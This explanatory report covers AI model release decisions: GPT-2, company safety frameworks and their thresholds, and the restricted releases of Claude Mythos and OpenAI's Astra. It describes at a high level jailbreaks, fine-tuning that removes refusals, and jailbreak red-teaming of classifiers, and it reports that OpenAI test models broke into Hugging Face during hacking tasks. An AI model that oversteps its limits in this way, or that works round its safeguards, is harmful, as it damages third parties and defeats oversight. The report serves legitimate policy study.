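# How AI developers decide which model types are too hazardous to release

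## What it means to release a model, and the GPT-2 precedent

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. A few models go only to users the developer has vetted, or to nobody outside the company. Developers who hold a model back usually cite the risk that it would help someone break into computers, make a pathogen, clone a voice or mass-produce false news. Developers mostly write their own criteria for these decisions, though governments make a related choice when they set export controls on AI technology.

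### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next word of a text by turning the text into numbers and combining them with billions of other numbers, called model weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights step by step until the predictions fit the training text. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights, however, are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model and alter it without the developer's knowledge.

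Running a large model still costs money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Much smaller models run on a personal computer.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user types into an app, or a customer's software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the servers return the answer. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can filter, log or refuse it.

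Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo safety training. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by changing its weights, so anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A small number of harmful examples is enough, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Filters are separate programs that run alongside a hosted model, and a person who runs the weights at home can leave them out. Hardware costs and the skill required limit who can remove the safeguards from the largest models, but only one capable team has to do it. As Tse and colleagues point out, that team can post the modified model for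 everyone else.

### The release options

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe these choices. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman argued that each step towards openness makes a model easier for outsiders to study and harder for its developer to control. She treated gating, or selecting who can use a model, as a further choice that a developer can combine with hosting or downloads. The table below adapts her scheme and lists the controls the developer keeps.

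| Release option | What outsiders get | Filter requests? | Monitor use? | Ban a user? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or an announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access | Use of the hosted model, for vetted users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access | Use of the hosted model, for the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The same, plus the means to train an adapted version on the developer's servers | Yes, though users may weaken the refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
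| Gated download | The weights, for approved users | No | No | Only from later downloads | No |
| Open-weight release | The weights, for anyone | No | No | No | No |
| Full publication | Weights, training data and code, for anyone | No | No | No | No |

There is a sharp difference between keeping a model's weights private and letting others download them. Developers who keep the weights differ in how many people they allow to use the model, but all of them can later change that decision. Once the weights are released, developers have only licence terms, which a malicious user can ignore, and some help from the companies that host downloads or run open models for customers. Gated download, a compromise in which only approved users receive the weights, has worked poorly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, from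 2023, as evidence that limits on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. Hosted models can also be misused through jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards, but their developers can see an attack and respond to it.

Staged release, one of Solaiman's six levels, has no row in the table because it is a schedule. The developer moves a model down the table in steps, or publishes larger and larger versions of it, and pauses along the way to watch for misuse. Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then API users got access, and finally the company published the weights. Developers can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

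### Irreversibility and marginal risk

A developer cannot undo the release of a model, though it can withhold one now and publish it later. Download sites can delete the file, which stops casual users, but existing copies keep circulating. The developer also cannot fix a fault in every copy, as it could on its own servers, because each user decides whether to install the update.

This asymmetry is a reason to wait whenever the danger is unclear. On its own, though, it would justify withholding even harmless models, and it leaves out the benefits lost by waiting. Published weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people who can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars build on the work of those who can. A developer needs some estimate of the harm that publication would add to weigh against these benefits.

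Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in misuse that an open model causes beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. To assess marginal risk, they first identify the attacker and the attack, then establish how common the harm already is and what defences exist. They then examine what the model changes, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They applied this method to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete, but noted that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

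The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what other developers have already released. If two companies train equally capable models, the first to release adds all of the new risk, and the second, a month later, adds almost none. A company behind the frontier can therefore defend a release that the leader could not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If that estimate is right, a leading developer that withholds its weights usually only delays the spread of a capability, though the delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it.

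If each developer measures its model against the last one published, each release may look acceptable while the total risk grows, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Comparing an open model with a rival's hosted model assumes that criminals can already use the hosted model's abilities, which is true only to the extent that its safeguards fail. Honest assessors who disagree about how well those safeguards work will reach different verdicts on the same release.

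### GPT-2

The first widely debated case of a developer withholding a language model for fear of misuse came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model was trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages, and it could often continue a prompt with a page of coherent prose within a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

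OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It argued that withholding the model would at first reduce the number of groups able to reproduce it and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which later accounts often attribute to OpenAI, does not appear in the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, traced the phrase to press coverage. OpenAI did not say what level of ability would make a model unfit to publish. Its evidence consisted of sample texts, scores on language benchmarks, and a trial in which it fine-tuned GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

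OpenAI set the schedule after the first release. In May, it adopted the term "staged release" and published the next size up. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, gives the sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (The early posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller versions.) Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the unpublished versions under legal agreements, an early form of restricted access.

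Other developers' work influenced OpenAI's decisions from the start. In May, OpenAI justified releasing the 355-million-parameter version partly by arguing that many others could already train a similar model. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich reproduced the model and decided not to publish it, while two students at Brown University published theirs, in part to show how feasible replication was.

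When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Several of its other findings were less comforting:

- Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.
- A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
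- OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

According to these findings, the full model was persuasive and adaptable to propaganda, and its text was hard to detect, but OpenAI still published it. The decision makes sense only as a judgment of marginal risk, meaning the risk the release added to that of models already available. OpenAI argued that the full model's text was barely more credible than that of the version it had released in August, and by November others had published larger models. But OpenAI had released the August version itself, so its earlier release helped to justify the later one.

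The finding of no misuse also deserves caution, because OpenAI had monitored public forums, where unskilled people talk. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and organised criminals are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by a former OpenAI intern, discusses critics' accusations that the company wanted hype. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to how OpenAI did it and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk of misuse they saw on forums. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that a staged release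 achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

OpenAI's motives are unclear from the record. If it had only wanted attention, it would have had little reason to spend nine months on partnerships and then publish results that weighed against releasing the model. But it announced a danger before it had much evidence of one, and the announcement made the model famous.

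OpenAI handled GPT-2's successor differently, offering GPT-3 only through an API in 2020. It gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run models of that size, and hosting the model would let the company respond to misuse. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam, and argued in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that it could not do this with an open-source model. Because the API both brought in revenue and helped limit misuse, we cannot tell from this choice which mattered more to OpenAI.

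Developers have since withheld far more capable models on similar grounds, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The GPT-2 case raises three questions about these decisions. The first is whether developers' criteria are consistent, since groups with nearly the same model in 2019 made opposite decisions. The second is whether the criteria depend on capability, since OpenAI withheld a model in February of that year and published it in November. The third is whether the criteria serve developers' commercial interests, since the safest way to offer a model is often also the way to charge for it.

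## How company safety frameworks turn test results into release decisions

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it did not say how dangerous a model had to be for the company to withhold it. Large developers now publish standards, usually called safety frameworks, for making that decision. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

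The procedure is much the same at all four companies. Each company chooses which harms to test for and decides in advance how much ability would be dangerous. It then tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

### Choosing the hazards

The frameworks deal only with disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it also meets four other conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability in question. The harm must have been impossible to cause at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible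 to remedy.

OpenAI tracks three hazards: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI worries that self-improvement could make new dangers appear faster than its staff can find and contain them.

Meta applies nearly the same conditions. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, a category that includes AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. OpenAI and Meta have set nuclear and radiological weapons aside for further study.

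Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability, so one of the best-known recent decisions to withhold a model did not come from a threshold in the company's own framework.

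### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI has two levels. A model is High if it makes an existing kind of attack much easier, and Critical if it opens up a kind without precedent. For hacking, either of two conditions makes a model Critical:

- It can find zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not know about, and build working exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
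- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when its user supplies only a general goal.

The table condenses the current thresholds in the three domains that matter most.

| Company and level | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would |
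| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Either of the two conditions above | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons; at a higher threshold, replaces the rare specialists needed for new ones | None | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
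| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | Substantially accelerates AI progress; at a higher threshold, automates any Google team that improves AI |
| Meta, High | Contributes substantially to the spread of known weapons or the development of new ones | Contributes substantially to cheaper large-scale attacks, automated zero-day exploitation or mass fraud | Does a senior research engineer's work, or substantially accelerates AI progress |

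The thresholds differ in how much they leave to judgment. Google's thresholds for weapons and hacking nearly restate the harm itself, so a tester still has to decide how much help from a model is enough to meet them. Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research more exactly, as a doubling of the pace of progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, AI advances ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an advance of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

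Most of these thresholds use a baseline from the past. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares help with new weapons to a world with only the AI models of 2023, and Google assumes no generative AI at all. These baselines partly answer the worry that total risk will creep upwards if each developer compares its model with the last one published, since a model doesn't count as safe just because rivals have caught up with it. Companies do consider rivals later, when they decide how strong their safeguards must be.

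### Testing the model

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. Its testers use the best available software tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model. For biological weapons, the testers ask about five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. High scores can lead to slower work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model.

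OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so a score alone does not determine the rating. OpenAI also treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Meta's framework gives the most numbers. Testers start with simple hacking puzzles and allow the model ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, its risk counts as "moderate or lower" and testing can stop. A model that solves at least 75% in any category gets a provisional High rating and is then tested on realistic attacks. It might keep that rating by breaking into one simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software.

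Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2024 it stopped committing to tests fixed in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or raise false alarms. Since February 2026 it has set out its case in a Risk Report every three to six months. The Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) published in August defends a chain of claims about sabotage by AI, including that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Such an argument can include evidence that no one planned for, but outsiders can't check whether it was strong enough in the way they can check whether a model scored 75%.

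### Adding safeguards and judging what risk remains

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that misuse is under control: that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misusers before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The third argument treats restricted access as a safeguard in its own right, so a company that doubts its filters can still release the model to users it has vetted.

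Anthropic promises to maintain protections for models that could help a novice make a known weapon. These include programs that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and defences against theft of the weights.

In Meta's example of an acceptable result on one set of questions about biological weapons, the model responds safely to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests under a typical range of jailbreaks. Safeguards could therefore count as "sufficient" even if jailbreaks succeeded on as many as 60% of the questions. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models.

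Google estimates the remaining risk by considering how well the safeguards worked in tests, how many people will get the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. If a model has reached a critical level, Google's staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough.

Unlike other thresholds, those for AI research affect how a company guards and uses its own models more than who else may use them, because the danger begins inside the company, where staff use a model before the public does. At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the only specific requirement is protection against theft and tampering. Google also reviews risky internal uses.

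### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At Meta, the decision is made by either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer.

Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

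Much of that objection applies to the other three companies. OpenAI promises outside testing only in some cases, and only when it is available and feasible. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the published report leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. At all four companies, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to sell or use it.

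### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

When a model tests as high-risk, the company usually releases it with more safeguards. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, High for biological risk and released it in July 2025. Meta's testers found that Muse Spark had probably reached High for chemistry and biology before safeguards were added. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the company then added protections, judged the remaining risk acceptable and put the model into its Meta AI assistant.

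Meta's change log documents the shift from prohibition to safeguards. In the 2025 version, the instruction was "Stop" for a Critical model and "Do not release" for a High model. In April 2026, Meta replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the thresholds. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to count, but now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one. The new rules therefore cover more models, but a High rating alone is no longer a reason to withhold a model.

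OpenAI has the plainest prohibition. For all three hazards, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework while its model Astra was apparently near the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release.

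The other companies' prohibitions are conditional too. Google allows a public release only after its governance function accepts the remaining risk. Meta must bring a High or Critical model down to moderate risk before deploying it. Part of Meta's definition of Critical covers a danger that it cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". That rules out the proposed release, but Meta could still choose a narrower one. None of the four companies names an ability that would rule out releasing a model regardless of its safeguards.

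The evaluation organisation METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, including these four, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The conditions differ greatly in what they require, and Meta and Anthropic both loosened theirs in 2026.

Safeguard requirements are much harder to meet if the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because most safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model. A rule that would only delay a hosted release can therefore prevent an open-weight one. Google may accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

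### When a rival releases a comparable model

Three of the four companies provide for the case where they hold back a model while a competitor offers the same ability with almost no safeguards. Would-be attackers can then go to the competitor, and the company that held back loses customers for little gain in safety.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

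The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's limits a race to the bottom. If two companies followed it, the one with weaker safeguards could not use the other's to justify cutting its own. But OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival, as long as they remained stronger than the rival's.

Google's ordinary assessment includes a comparison with other developers' models. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, its staff may conclude that releasing another adds little risk. They may also accept weaker protection against theft of the model's weights for similar reasons. Google does not commit to announcing such a decision or to maintaining a higher standard than its rivals.

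Anthropic makes this argument harder to use. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must publish its comparison with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve. Meta has no such clause, although its testers compare each new model with similar ones from other developers.

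The case for these clauses is strongest when a rival's model is already available for download, because nobody can take it back. The case is weaker for hosted models, because the rival may fix its safeguards later, and because a second unguarded service gives attackers another place to go when the first one bans them. The company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside, and it has a commercial reason to find them poor.

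### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy went further than any of the current ones. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

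Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not predict.

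The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could help to create new biological weapons protect the weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as those it already uses, applied to more kinds of request. Readers can therefore see where the company's commitments fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

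Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, in which case it must match their standard. In other situations, Anthropic can choose whether to pause, though it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

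A critic can reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. If every developer makes Anthropic's argument, nobody pauses. Anthropic's conditional promises are meant to avoid this outcome by committing it to caution if others are cautious too. But they depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether the conditions hold, and in those cases it has no duty to delay.

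The reply is strong on the promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will never stop alone. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself.

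On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's safety policy had not changed by 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

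If Anthropic paused because it believed it was ahead of everyone else, its policy requires it to wait until it has made a strong safety case or lost its lead. A pause at its own discretion can end at any time. Amodei's longer-term answer is legislation, which could impose the same delay on competitors and so remove Anthropic's main objection to pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back".

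### Hazards outside the frameworks

OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019 included misleading news, impersonation and spam. Most of these would now fall outside its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked hazards in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. But OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

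None of the four companies sets a threshold for cloning a person's voice or making sexual images of someone without consent. These harms usually reach one victim at a time, so even when there are many victims, no single event kills thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta comes closest with its threshold for mass fraud, which includes impersonation scams. But that threshold is about automating the whole operation, from choosing victims to laundering the money, and a convincing fake voice would be only one part of that.

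Many voice and image models also fall outside the frameworks because of their size and purpose. Meta's framework applies to general-purpose models that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or that seem likely to match or exceed the most dangerous existing models in one of its catastrophic domains. A small model that only copies voices meets neither test. The companies address harms from such models mainly through usage policies, filters and bans. These restrict use but don't set a level of ability at which a developer must withhold a model.

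## General-purpose models restricted for their hacking ability

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them, with almost no human help. Each company withheld its model from the public at first, then later sold a version with most of the hacking functions blocked and kept fuller access for vetted defenders.

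### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. It had not taken this precaution with earlier models. A leak in March revealed the model's existence, according to Davies in *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public.

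Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had judged the risks that the policy does cover, such as help with biological weapons, to be low.

Anthropic gave access to the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic charged $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a partner sent to the model and $125 for every million the model produced. It also promised up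 to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain Anthropic's reasoning. They expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because software developers will use them to fix flaws before release. In the short run, attackers could gain more "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models". Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could start work before other developers had comparable models.

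### How good the model was at hacking

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the victim would not allow. Anthropic worried most about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for its limited release.

The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, used flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step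 once, but Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Users did not need security expertise to produce exploits with the model. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so a developer that improves a model's programming is likely to make it better at hacking too.

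Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched and naming them would have helped attackers. The company instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from its unpublished write-ups. When it releases a write-up, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document already existed in April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is.

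Independent evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claims about exploits but is more mixed on finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a government test, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model still could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development.

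In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects to Anthropic's "trust us" approach to its data. Some evidence from people who maintain open-source projects supports the first point. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, quotes a Linux maintainer who had seen AI-written bug reports turn from rubbish into real findings about a month before the announcement. Few outsiders could have been using Mythos Preview then, so other models were evidently already good at finding flaws.

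Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The two searches covered different code, and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Schneier's objection also does not weaken the Firefox exploit results, which bear most directly on what an attacker could do. Willison, an independent software developer, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to create buzz, but that the caution was justified in this case.

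### One model sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. On 22 May, its progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic repeated this in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. On 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

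Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and several other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5, and at launch only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced, which was 40% of what Glasswing partners had paid for Mythos Preview.

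Nobody claimed that the model had become less dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, with the best cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The case for release therefore rested on the classifiers, for which Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence:

- With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests, so they show only that the classifiers recognise open requests.
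- An outside partner sent single requests for help with attacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none.
- Outside hackers, whom Anthropic paid for successful jailbreaks, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal one, meaning a method that works on many different forbidden requests.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief period of testing.

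The last result deserves the most weight because a skilled team made progress within a short visit, and a criminal group can keep trying for months. Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to catch the attackers first. To help catch them, it began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

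Safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were "robust enough for a general release" on 9 June, which is harder to explain. Anthropic said that it had been improving them for months, so the last tests may have finished that week. The two posts also describe different goals. On 2 June the difficulty was to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough", since the same question can come from an attacker or a defender. The safeguards of 9 June were strong but deliberately imprecise, and Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It estimated that they would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. This approach let Anthropic release the model sooner but made it less useful, mostly for security professionals and biologists outside its programmes. Anthropic gave no figure in advance for how robust the safeguards had to be, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly they passed.

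### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI made its decision after a serious accident. In July 2026, models that it was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, then in development, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it isolated its systems better and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. After several days of new test results, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. This put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe, so OpenAI tightened its controls before it knew whether the model had reached that level. It encrypted the model's weights and restricted access to them, monitored every use in which the model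 could act on its own, and stopped internal work that did not meet the new standard.

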